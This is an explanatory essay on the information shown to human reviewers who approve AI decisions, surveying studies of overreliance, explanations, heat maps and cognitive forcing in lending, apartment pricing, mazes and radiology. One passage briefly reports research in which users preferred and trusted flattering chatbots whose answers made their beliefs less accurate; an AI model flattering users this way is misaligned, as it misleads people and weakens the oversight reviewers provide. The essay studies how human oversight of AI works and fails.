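# What to Show a Human Reviewer Before They Approve an AI Decision

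## What a reviewer can be shown, and how to tell whether it helps

Many organisations require a person to approve an AI system's decision before it takes effect. Banks do this with loans, hospitals with diagnoses, and software companies with code changes. This arrangement, called "human oversight" or keeping a "human in the loop", is meant to stop wrong decisions before they do harm. The reviewer usually has only a few minutes and whatever is on the screen. The review package is everything they have in front of them at that moment.

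For *Crediting Humans* (2025), Züger, Mahlow and colleagues interviewed 19 experts about consumer lending in Germany. One of them, a bank advisor, described a customer who had accepted a severance offer shortly before retirement. His pension would start in ten months, and the severance money would easily last until then. The bank's rating system had no place to record any of this, so it treated him as having no income. In the banks they studied, staff see the system's recommendation as a traffic light, with green for approval, red for refusal and yellow for referral to a risk analyst. Managers explained that these systems follow fixed rules, although front-line staff call them AI. A system that had learned from past loans could make the same mistake. Suppose the light is red and a loan officer has to sign off the refusal. Her review package could contain any of the following.

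| Part of the package | What the loan officer would see | What she can use it to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Age, employment status, account history, an income field that reads zero | Whether she would decide the same way from the same facts |
| Output with confidence | A red light, perhaps with an estimated 80% chance that refusal is right | What the system proposes, and how often to expect such proposals to be wrong |
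| Internal state | How much the income field counted towards the score or, in a neural network, the activations (the numbers its units produce) | How the model got from the input to the output |
| Configuration | Model version, refusal threshold, the rules for this type of loan | Whether the system ran as the bank intended |
| Stated reasons | "No regular income" | What account of the decision the system gives |
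| Independent evidence | The severance agreement and the pension notice | Whether the decision is right, however the system reached it |

Most of this package would not help the applicant. The configuration is correct, and the stated reason is true. The internal state points to the income field, which is the right place to look, but the field shows zero. Even the confidence figure may be sound, since most applicants with no income probably are bad risks. The officer might notice and question a large deposit in the account history, but only the severance agreement and the pension notice would resolve the question.

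Other parts of the package are useful for catching other mistakes. If a clerk typed a monthly income of €320 instead of €3,200, the officer can catch it by comparing the input data with a payslip. If someone loaded the refusal threshold for business loans, she would see it immediately in the configuration, but from the pension notice she could tell only that the refusal looked odd. Ranking the parts of a package therefore requires some idea of which errors the system makes.

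*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists cues that an overseer might need, including valid confidence estimates, violations of domain rules, disagreement with outside benchmarks, and signs that the system is working in conditions unlike those it was trained on. It also distinguishes between having a cue, noticing it, and interpreting it correctly. A longer package helps only with having cues, and it can overload the reviewer and make cues harder to notice.

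In theory, independent evidence can help a reviewer in a way that an explanation of the AI's recommendation cannot. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares real reviewers with an ideally rational one who knows how cases, AI recommendations and outcomes are related. Once that ideal reviewer has the input data and the recommendation, an explanation changes nothing, because it contains no further information about the case. The pension notice would help even this reviewer, because it does add information. An explanation may well help real reviewers by drawing their attention to something they would have missed, but it would do so by making existing information easier to use, and whether it does has to be tested by experiment. The UK's data protection regulator gave similar advice in 2019. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog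 post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the regulator said reviewers should have information that the AI system did not consider, since otherwise they tend to lean on its output.

Evidence from real lending fits this, though the effect is modest. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Its AI model uses over 20,000 variables to produce a report recommending approval or denial, an amount, an interest rate and a term. A loan officer then talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. Officers added more profit, relative to the AI's recommendation, when their notes recorded details such as a family member's promise to help with repayments or the story behind a lawsuit. They added less when the case was complex or when they were probably tired. These two conditions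 accounted for 38% of the study's explanatory power, compared with 10% for the extra information. The results are correlations, and the profit under the AI's terms is an estimate, but they suggest that good evidence can fail to help a reviewer who is too tired or overloaded to use it.

### Understanding the model is not the same as catching its errors

A reviewer can understand a model well enough to say how it behaves and why, yet fail to reject its wrong outputs, because recognizing them usually takes knowledge of the case. A loan officer might know that the rating system refuses anyone whose income field reads zero, predict its verdict on the next ten applicants, and still approve a mistaken refusal. Another officer who knows nothing about the system but has read the pension notice would stop that refusal.

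*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, recommends that systems provide confidence scores and a clear rationale. It also warns that explanations tend to clarify routine decisions but may not reveal the model's limits in unusual cases, where the reviewer matters most. It cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short vignettes. When the system recommended the wrong treatment and gave an easily understood explanation, the clinicians made significantly worse choices. Microsoft, in a design pattern for explaining single decisions, advises against explaining a decision when the system has low confidence in it, and suggests communicating the uncertainty instead. An explanation may also be unfaithful, meaning that the reasons it gives don't match what caused the output.

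People have long hoped to check a machine by following its reasoning. In the 1970s, doctors using MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised on bacterial infections, could type "why" when it asked for a fact and see the rule it was working through. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why following along might not be enough. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, where a computer runs the process and a person watches it. Skills fade without practice, so an operator who only watches gradually becomes inexperienced, yet usually has to take over when something has gone wrong. People also cannot watch attentively for much more than half an hour if almost nothing happens. And companies install the computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, who can therefore judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called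 this an "impossible task". She argued that if a person must check the details, the computer has to decide by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if other methods would be more efficient. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies her argument to AI agents, whose users also suffer from approval fatigue as requests pile up.

### Two ways to get it wrong

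Overreliance is accepting an AI output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) treats automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other available evidence, as one cause of overreliance. Overreliance can also occur without it. If the loan officer's package contains nothing about the severance money and she signs the refusal, she has overrelied on the system, but she had no contrary evidence to neglect. If the pension notice was on her screen and she followed the red light anyway, that looks like automation bias. Adding the notice to the package fixes the first problem but does little for the second. Expertise does not fully protect reviewers either. In a study described in the EDPS paper, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and even the experienced ones became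 significantly less accurate when the suggestion was wrong.

To find out whether a package helps, one has to count both the wrong decisions that reviewers approve and the right ones that they reject. For example, if a system makes 1,000 decisions and 50 are wrong, reviewers handle them all correctly when they approve the 950 right ones and reject the other 50.

| | Wrong decisions caught (of 50) | Correct decisions rejected (of 950) | Handled correctly |
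|---|---|---|---|
| Package A | 20 (40%) | 38 (4%) | 93.2% |
| Package B | 10 (20%) | 19 (2%) | 94.1% |
| Approving everything | 0 | 0 | 95.0% |

Overall accuracy is higher with package B than with package A, and higher still if reviewers simply approve every decision. Accuracy rises as reviewers catch fewer errors because correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. Rejecting even a small share of the correct decisions therefore lowers accuracy more than catching errors raises it.

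Whether package A is worth having depends on how much worse a missed error is than a false rejection. The accuracy column weights the two equally, but in most settings that call for a human reviewer they are not equally bad. If wrongly rejecting a correct decision does one unit of harm, perhaps an hour of rework, and a missed error does 1.9, all three rows total 95 units. If a missed error does 10, the total is 500 units for approving everything, 419 for package B and 338 for package A. Below 1.9, the order reverses and approving everything does the least harm. These totals leave out the time and effort that checking takes, which counts against any package that is slow to read.

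The two counts also allow a further check. Perhaps package A merely makes reviewers more suspicious, so that they reject more of everything. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a problem in signal detection, the theory of how people pick out a signal from noise. So do Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, who are designing tests of how well job candidates work with AI. The standard measure of sensitivity is

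d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct decisions rejected),

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For package A this gives −0.25 + 1.75 = 1.50, and for package B −0.84 + 2.05 = 1.21. On this measure, reviewers with package A are better at telling wrong decisions from right ones, as well as quicker to reject.

How readily a reviewer should reject a decision depends on the stakes. In the formula that Peh and colleagues use, if there are 19 correct decisions for every wrong one and the stakes are equal, the reviewer should reject once the evidence is 19 times as likely to come from a wrong decision as from a right one. If the stakes in a wrong decision are 19 times as high, the evidence only has to be more likely to come from a wrong decision than a right one.

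Package B also illustrates a puzzle that Guo and colleagues found in published experiments, where people working with an AI often do worse than the AI alone. Reviewers with package B score below the unaided system, which suggests they should defer to it more, but 40 of their 59 mistakes are wrong outputs that they accepted, which suggests they should defer less. Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating how often people follow the AI when they disagree with it from how well they choose when to do so. Telling reviewers to trust the system more or less changes only how often they follow it, while a better package should help them choose when to follow it.

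Published rates also have to be read with their denominators. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports underreliance of 3.9% and overreliance of 1.7%. The first figure is a percentage of the cases where the AI could have helped, and the second is a percentage of the cases where the team started out right. The second figure therefore excludes cases where a team started with a wrong answer and accepted advice that was also wrong, though these would count as overreliance under the definition above. Underreliance was also far above its average in some cases, rising to 64.5% when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer.

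All of these measures require knowing which decisions were wrong, which is often impossible in ordinary work. A bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid, so Chen and colleagues could study only loans that officers had approved. Researchers get around this by using cases whose answers they already know or by planting errors. Peh and colleagues use code to insert mistakes into an AI's draft, and recommend putting true but surprising statements next to them so that a candidate who distrusts everything gets no credit for it. With five planted errors instead of 50, package A's advantage would be two catches against one, which could easily be luck.

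It is much easier to ask reviewers whether the package helped, but their answers are poor evidence of whether it did. After reviewing 22 studies that measured reliance by what people did, Raees and Papangelis conclude that ratings of trust do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. Someone can trust a system because it usually agrees with them, or distrust it and follow it anyway. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so even the behavioural evidence is weak evidence about professionals. Ratings of confidence have the same weakness as ratings of trust, because a reviewer who misses an error does not know she missed it and so has no reason to feel less sure.

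Reviewers can even prefer the less helpful package. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred and trusted chatbots that flattered them, and an analysis of real conversations in which users favourably rated exchanges that had made their beliefs less accurate. The qualities that make a package pleasant to read and quick to approve may also let errors through.

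## Apartment prices and mazes: experiments that showed people how a model decided

If seeing how a model works helps people catch its mistakes, the effect should be easiest to find with a model simple enough to work out on paper. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues looked for this effect in four experiments with 3,800 online workers (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). Participants estimated what apartments in one Manhattan neighbourhood had sold for, most with help from a pricing model. They all saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, the square footage and the distance from the subway.

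The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each fact by a fixed number, called a coefficient, and adds up the results. One version used only bathrooms and square footage, and the other used all eight facts. Participants saw either the coefficients and the sum (a "clear" model) or only the final price (a "black box"). For all but one of the twelve test apartments, both versions gave the same price after rounding to the nearest $100,000, so differences between the groups on those apartments came from the display.

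Anyone who saw the two-feature version could compute a price from it:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The model prices an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet at $350,000 + $925,000 − $260,000 = $1,015,000, which is roughly right, since it sold for $925,000. But the formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. To exploit this, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which the formula prices at $1,516,000. With one bathroom, the price would have been $816,000. A participant who could see the coefficients could also see that the two extra bathrooms added $700,000.

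### People who understood the model were worse at correcting it

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments, learning the true price of each, and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, participants who had a model guessed the price it would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate. Everyone saw the two apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms last, because people tend to trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake.

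People with the clear two-feature model were much better than the other groups at guessing what it would say, so by that measure they understood it. Yet on the ten ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs, even though they reported slightly more confidence in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Following the model would have made their estimates more accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the average errors as $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people with the model and $200,000 for the model alone.

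The model's price for the three-bathroom apartment was too high, so people needed to move away from it. Both the clear and black-box groups gave higher estimates than people who had no model, and the clear group, who could see the model's coefficients, stayed closest to its price. The paper's variance table implies a small gap between the clear and black-box groups, about $37,000 or 0.19 standard deviations. The apartment has no true price to compare the estimates with.

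Results were less conclusive for the other odd apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The clear and black-box groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's price, but the clear groups missed the actual sale price by more.

New York prices are unfamiliar to most people, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten. The pattern was the same, and the gap on the three-bathroom apartment was larger, at about 0.34 standard deviations.

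### Information overload, and what removed it

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations. One was information overload, where participants who had coefficients to read might not notice that the apartment was strange. The other was anchoring, where a number already in view pulls a later estimate towards it. People with a clear model could work out its inflated price in advance, and their guess at that price stayed on the screen while they made their own estimate. People with a black box guessed that the model's price would be lower, apparently because they assumed the model would adjust for the odd layout.

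In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants priced all twelve apartments before learning there would be a model. They then saw the model's price next to their own estimate, which they could revise. The gap between the clear and black-box groups disappeared. Overload could explain this, since participants had already had to look at each apartment to price it. But the anchor had also changed, from a guess about the model to the participant's own estimate.

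The fourth experiment had 800 participants and used only the two-feature model. Participants no longer guessed the model's price, so they could not anchor on that guess. Half of them also saw a red warning, on the odd apartments only, that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and that they should take it into account. The gap disappeared among participants who saw the warning but came back among those who didn't, so anchoring on a guess could not have been its only cause.

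| Experiment | Difference in procedure | Clear-model group closer to the inflated price by (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guess the model's price, then estimate | 0.19 |
| 2 | As in 1, with prices divided by ten | 0.34 |
| 3 | Estimate before hearing of the model | 0.01 |
| 4, no warning | No guess of the model's price | 0.37 |
| 4, with warning | As above, odd layout flagged | 0.00 |

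These figures are for the 726-square-foot apartment with three bathrooms, calculated from the test statistics in the paper. The last experiment also included an even more unusual apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. For that apartment, the warning reduced the gap from about 0.35 to 0.16, but both the reduction and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

Information overload is consistent with these results, though the researchers did not measure what participants looked at. But two coefficients are not much to read, and if quantity were the problem, participants should have done worse with eight. In the first experiment, the number of features made no significant difference on the three-bathroom apartment. The eight-coefficient display did have the worst results on ordinary apartments, but the researchers noticed this only after the fact. Visible arithmetic may also make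 a price look justified.

The coefficients still helped the researchers, who could design the misleading three-bathroom example because they had seen that the formula added $350,000 per bathroom. Someone testing a model before it is used can likewise use the coefficients to look for cases the model would get wrong. A reviewer judging a single apartment probably gains more from a warning that it is unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to give such warnings and hiding the internals until the reviewer asks for them. In their experiment, the warnings were always correct because the researchers had chosen the unusual apartments themselves.

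Even when reviewers estimate first, what they have already learned about the model may influence their estimates. In a pilot, participants estimated each apartment's price just before seeing the model's price. Those with the clear two-feature model gave first estimates that were already closer to the model's, probably because they had picked up the coefficients from earlier apartments. A loan officer who has worked with a rating system for years may have learned its patterns in the same way, and her own estimates would then repeat some of its mistakes.

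### Explanations that made right and wrong answers more convincing

The pricing model was much better at the task than the people using it. Bansal and colleagues argue that this imbalance makes many studies hard to interpret. When an AI is far more accurate than its users, anything that makes them accept its answers more often will raise their accuracy, even an explanation they haven't read. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions that the AI and unaided people answered about equally well.

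The studies involved 1,626 online workers. Some judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative. The AI was right about 84% of them, and unaided people in pilot tests scored 85% to 87%. Others answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test, on which the AI scored 65% and people 67%. The AI was a version of RoBERTa, a language model far smaller than today's, trained separately for reviews and for logic questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation, which either highlighted the words or phrases that supported the verdict on a review or gave a short written argument for a logic question.

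People judging beer reviews were right 89% of the time when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for unaided people in the main study. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer, they were right 88% of the time, which is not a significant difference. Explanations brought no significant gain on the book reviews or the law questions either. For beer reviews and law questions, explanations for the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which left average accuracy about the same.

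The law questions show how this could happen. The researchers started with explanations from a preparation book, which covered only the correct answers, and wrote an argument for every wrong option in the same tone and about as concise. A participant who received a wrong recommendation therefore also received a competent argument for it. This was a severe test in 2021, but it resembles a present-day chatbot, which can argue fluently for whatever answer it has given. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) similarly reports that later work found people tend to believe plausible long written explanations without examining their logic. It proposes showing supportive explanations only when the user's trust is low, in the hope of reducing underreliance without an equal rise in overreliance.

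Book reviews were an exception, where explaining the recommended answer made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy. Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants learned to rely on the AI less after a few obvious mistakes, which would mean that knowing the right answer protected them.

The researchers also tried showing the evidence for the two most likely answers when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those questions, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting an answer helps only if the reviewer can then find the right one. On the law questions, 63% of participants who saw these adaptive explanations said the AI's assistance helped them, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence, though the two groups were about equally accurate.

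Guo and colleagues distinguish how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. Applying this distinction, they found that participants answering the law questions lost little by following the AI slightly too often, and much more by following it on the wrong questions.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a different pattern from Bansal and colleagues. Written explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, with a confidence interval running from no effect to a 33% increase. The improvement was 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. There was no measurable drop in how often people overrode wrong advice, but breaking the advice into finer parts did make people measurably less likely to override it when it was wrong.

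### The cost of checking

A participant had to work through a law question to check an argument about it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that this is why explanations often fail to help. If checking an explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, people will often skip it. On this account, overreliance is a choice about where to spend effort, and it depends on how much time and effort it takes to find out whether an output is right.

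Five studies with 731 people tested the idea using mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which could be reached, and a simulated AI recommended the right one 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the recommended exit. Others also saw a highlighted path leading to it, or the same path as written directions ("left, up, right"). When the recommendation was wrong, the path went through a wall.

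For example, suppose a right answer is worth 100 points to the person and accepting the AI's exit takes no effort. Accepting is then worth 80 points on average. Suppose also that careful work, with or without help, always leads to the right exit. Careful work is then worth 100 points minus the effort it takes.

| What the person does | Value on a small maze | Value on a large maze |
|---|---|---|
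| Accepts the AI's exit unchecked | 80 | 80 |
| Solves the maze alone | 100 − 5 = 95 | 100 − 30 = 70 |
| Checks the written directions | 100 − 6 = 94 | 100 − 28 = 72 |
| Checks the highlighted path | 100 − 4 = 96 | 100 − 10 = 90 |

On the small maze, doing the work is worth the effort whatever the AI shows, so an explanation has little overreliance to remove. On the large maze, accepting the AI's answer is better than solving the maze alone, and written directions don't change that. A highlighted path makes checking worthwhile because people can quickly follow the line and look for a wall. In general, checking is worthwhile when the effort, measured in points, is less than the chance that the AI is wrong times the value of a right answer, which here is 0.2 × 100 = 20 points. If the right answer were worth 200 points, the limit would rise to 40, and even solving the large maze alone would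 be worth the effort.

The results largely followed this pattern. Highlighted paths made no difference on the smallest mazes, 10 squares by 10, and clearly reduced overreliance on the largest, 50 by 50. On the middle size, the estimated reduction fell between the two and could have been due to chance. Written directions led to more overreliance than highlighted paths on both the middle and largest sizes, and appeared to be no better than no explanation. Overreliance fell when the bonus for a correct answer was 50 cents instead of one cent. People would also give up more pay for an explanation when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to read.

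In a small exploratory study, the researchers made the path turn blue after it crossed a wall. Overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version. Checking the path this way takes very little effort because the display marks the error.

The cost-benefit account does not explain everything that Bansal and colleagues found. If people ignore explanations that are too hard to check, those explanations should not affect their errors, and the written directions seem to fit this pattern. But on the law questions, explanations made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. This is plausibly because the law explanations included arguments for their conclusions, while a list of turns does not. An explanation that is hard to check but easy to believe may therefore be worse than none. Vasconcelos and colleagues themselves suggest that the review task was too easy for explanations to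 help and that the law explanations were too complicated.

Mazes also make explanations look more useful than they usually are. A highlighted path is close to a worked solution, and anyone can check it against the maze without knowing anything about the AI. Most explanations of real models can't be checked this way, including the loan officer's view of how much the income field counted and the heat maps that hospitals show to clinicians. The explanations in the maze studies also always reflected the AI's reasoning accurately, and when that reasoning was wrong, they contained a visible fault. Vasconcelos and colleagues caution that they don't know how far their results extend to high-stakes work or to explanations that give only a rough idea of why a model reached its output.

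The amount of effort worth spending on a check also falls as the AI improves. If the AI in the example were right 98% of the time, a check would be worthwhile only if it took less than 2 points' worth of effort, and even the highlighted path would take too much effort to check. An organisation can still want the check, because a missed error may do it far more than 100 points' worth of harm. But a reviewer's effort depends on what is at stake for her. To keep her checking, the organisation has to make checks easier as the system gets better, or give her a larger stake in the result. Records of an agent's work, which can run to many pages, raise the same problem on a larger scale.

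### Making people think before they see the advice

A different approach is to make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, call this cognitive forcing, a term from medicine, where doctors use checklists and pauses to interrupt snap diagnoses. Their psychological account differs somewhat from the maze researchers'. They think people seldom weigh each explanation separately and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence, and that the mere presence of explanations can improve that impression.

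Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them by estimating how much carbohydrate they would save and how similar they would taste. Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note when the AI was uncertain. Others used one of three forcing designs, which made them click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first and then decide whether to change it.

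The forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the explanation alone, but did not eliminate it. Even with forcing, participants followed some wrong suggestions where they would have chosen better without the AI. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so a forcing design may be less effective for other reviewers, even though they need it more.

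Forcing also made people less likely to accept correct suggestions, as Vasconcelos and colleagues point out, so some of the reduction in overreliance may have come from participants rejecting more suggestions of every kind. Fogliato and colleagues' experiment on re-arrest predictions, which Guo and colleagues describe, gives another reason for caution. Some participants made their own prediction before they saw the AI's, while others saw the case and the AI's prediction together. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference between the groups in accuracy or in either kind of error.

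In the maze example, forcing works by removing what a person saves by accepting the AI's answer unchecked. If she has to solve the large maze before she sees the AI's exit, she uses up the 30 points anyway, but the organisation also loses most of the labour that the AI was supposed to save. A 30-second wait takes less effort, but a reviewer can let the time pass without checking anything. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies the idea to plans that an AI makes for a piece of writing, warns that too much disruption can overload people and make them perform worse. Forcing may be easiest to justify when a system can pick out the unusual or high-stakes cases and delay only those.

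### Results pooled across experiments

These experiments are a few among hundreds. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared each human-AI combination with either the human alone or the AI alone, whichever performed better on average. The combinations did worse than the better of the two by an average of 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but they did better than humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations.

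Neither explanations nor displays of the system's confidence made a significant difference to either comparison. The researchers suggest that others in their field pay less attention to both. That may go too far for explanations, since the category includes highlighted words, coefficients, written arguments and other forms that vary greatly in how easy they are to check. The average effect could be near zero even if some forms helped and others did harm. The pooled result is good evidence against expecting just any kind of explanation to improve decisions.

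Relative skill mattered much more. When humans were better than the AI at a task, the two together beat either alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for two tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. This implies that the same display can work well for one reviewer and badly for another.

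Most of these experiments scored average performance, which may be the wrong measure for a safety check. Vaccaro and colleagues note that including a person can be worthwhile if she prevents rare but very serious errors, even if she lowers overall accuracy. Their results also vary so widely between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace.

The experiments are also old by the standards of the field. The pricing model was a linear formula, the law questions went to a small language model, and the maze and meal experiments used simulated AIs. In *AutoAnalysis*, published in October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone ran a new analysis covering only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers, with small human audits. The outcome was similar. Humans and AI together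 did better than humans alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison.

This time explanations were associated with larger gains over humans working alone. The researchers call the finding exploratory because studies with explanations may differ from the others in other ways, and because the analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons. The finding also doesn't show how explanations affected people's decisions. In the decision tasks, the AI alone did significantly better than the humans alone, so explanations that made people accept more of its answers, whether right or wrong, would have produced the same gain.

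## Hospital diagnosis: patient history and heat maps

Most participants in the apartment, maze and review experiments were online workers who had the same facts as the AI. Clinicians often have information that the software lacks. For example, a cloudy patch on a chest X-ray can be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is more likely if the patient has a persistent cough, and cancer is more likely if the patient doesn't. A radiologist who has the patient's notes can take the cough into account, but software that processes only the image cannot.

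One large experiment varied whether radiologists had this kind of history. Another varied whether clinicians saw a heat map, a coloured overlay marking the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the model's prediction. Together, the two experiments allow an indirect comparison between information the model lacks and information about the model.

### Patient history improved diagnoses, but AI predictions did not

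Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. Each radiologist read some X-rays alone, some with AI predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The predictions were probabilities that particular abnormalities were present. They came from CheXpert, a neural network that was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and used only the image.

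For each abnormality, the radiologists gave a probability and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared these answers with the average judgement of five chest specialists. The main analysis covered two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

The radiologists' probabilities were off by 22 percentage points on average. Seeing the patient history reduced this error by 4.0%, or roughly one percentage point. Seeing the AI's predictions made no significant difference, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The predictions did shrink the gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%, and the radiologists took about 4% longer when they could see them. The history helped about as much with the AI's predictions as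 without them.

The result for history calls for caution because the five specialists also had the history when they set the standard. This may partly explain why radiologists who read the same notes moved closer to them. The findings held under several other definitions of the standard, including one based on other participants' answers, but none was based on what the patients turned out to have.

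### Counting the same X-ray twice

The AI's average effect was close to zero because gains on some cases offset losses on others. Its predictions helped when it was confident that an abnormality was absent and did harm when it gave a mid-range probability. They also helped when radiologists were unsure and did harm when radiologists were already confident that the abnormality was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a formula for how people combine evidence:

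log odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds from the radiologist's own reading)

A radiologist who weighed everything correctly would have b and d equal to 1, and would count as evidence only what the AI added to her own reading. The researchers estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own judgement, which is the opposite of automation bias. Underweighting alone should not have made their diagnoses worse, because a radiologist who underweights good evidence still moves in the right direction, only not far enough.

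The harm came instead from radiologists mistakenly treating the AI's prediction as if it came from a separate source. Both use the same X-ray, so their evidence overlaps. Suppose 10% of patients have some abnormality. A radiologist has examined a cloudy patch, judged it harmless and put the probability of the abnormality at 10%. The AI gives 30% because of the same patch. If its prediction reflects only what she has already considered, she should stay at 10%. If she treated it as separate evidence and gave it full weight, she would move to 30%. With the weights the researchers estimated, she would end up at about 17%.

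To check this account, Agarwal and colleagues sorted readings by what the mistake should do to them.

| If the radiologist treats the AI's prediction as separate evidence, she will | Share of readings | Change in average error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Move in the right direction, and not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 points |
| Move in the right direction, perhaps too far | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
| Move in the wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 points |

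Weighted by their shares, the three changes add up to about 0.2 points, which is why the average showed almost nothing.

These radiologists gave the AI too little weight, whereas the 27 in the mammogram study from the EDPS paper followed it too readily. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that when the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The 27 radiologists saw a definite category instead of a probability, and the first ten suggestions were always right, to make the system credible. Either difference could explain why they deferred more. Telling all clinicians to trust AI more, or all of them to trust it less, would therefore be wrong for some.

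Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its predictions. Where the AI was confident and its predictions improved the radiologists' answers, the AI alone did better still. When it was uncertain, radiologists did better without its predictions. These results are averages, however, and the effect varied widely between radiologists, 48% of whom improved with the AI's help.

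### Heat maps did not expose a biased model

A heat map might help by showing that the model relied on something irrelevant, which a bare probability cannot show. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a trial published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. Their 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause. For every patient, they had the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray.

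After two cases without AI, participants saw three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the participants also saw heat maps. The trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, lists three biases, and each participant encountered one of them. Depending on the bias, the model always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, heart failure for patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, or COPD for patients whose X-rays the researchers had altered with a certain filter.

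Without AI, participants' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. The table shows how far accuracy moved from there, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Predictions only | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, heat maps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, but the confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 to a gain of 7.2. The heat maps may therefore have had no effect, or they may have reversed more than half of the accuracy loss caused by the biased model. Clinicians who saw the heat maps were still much less accurate than they had been without AI.

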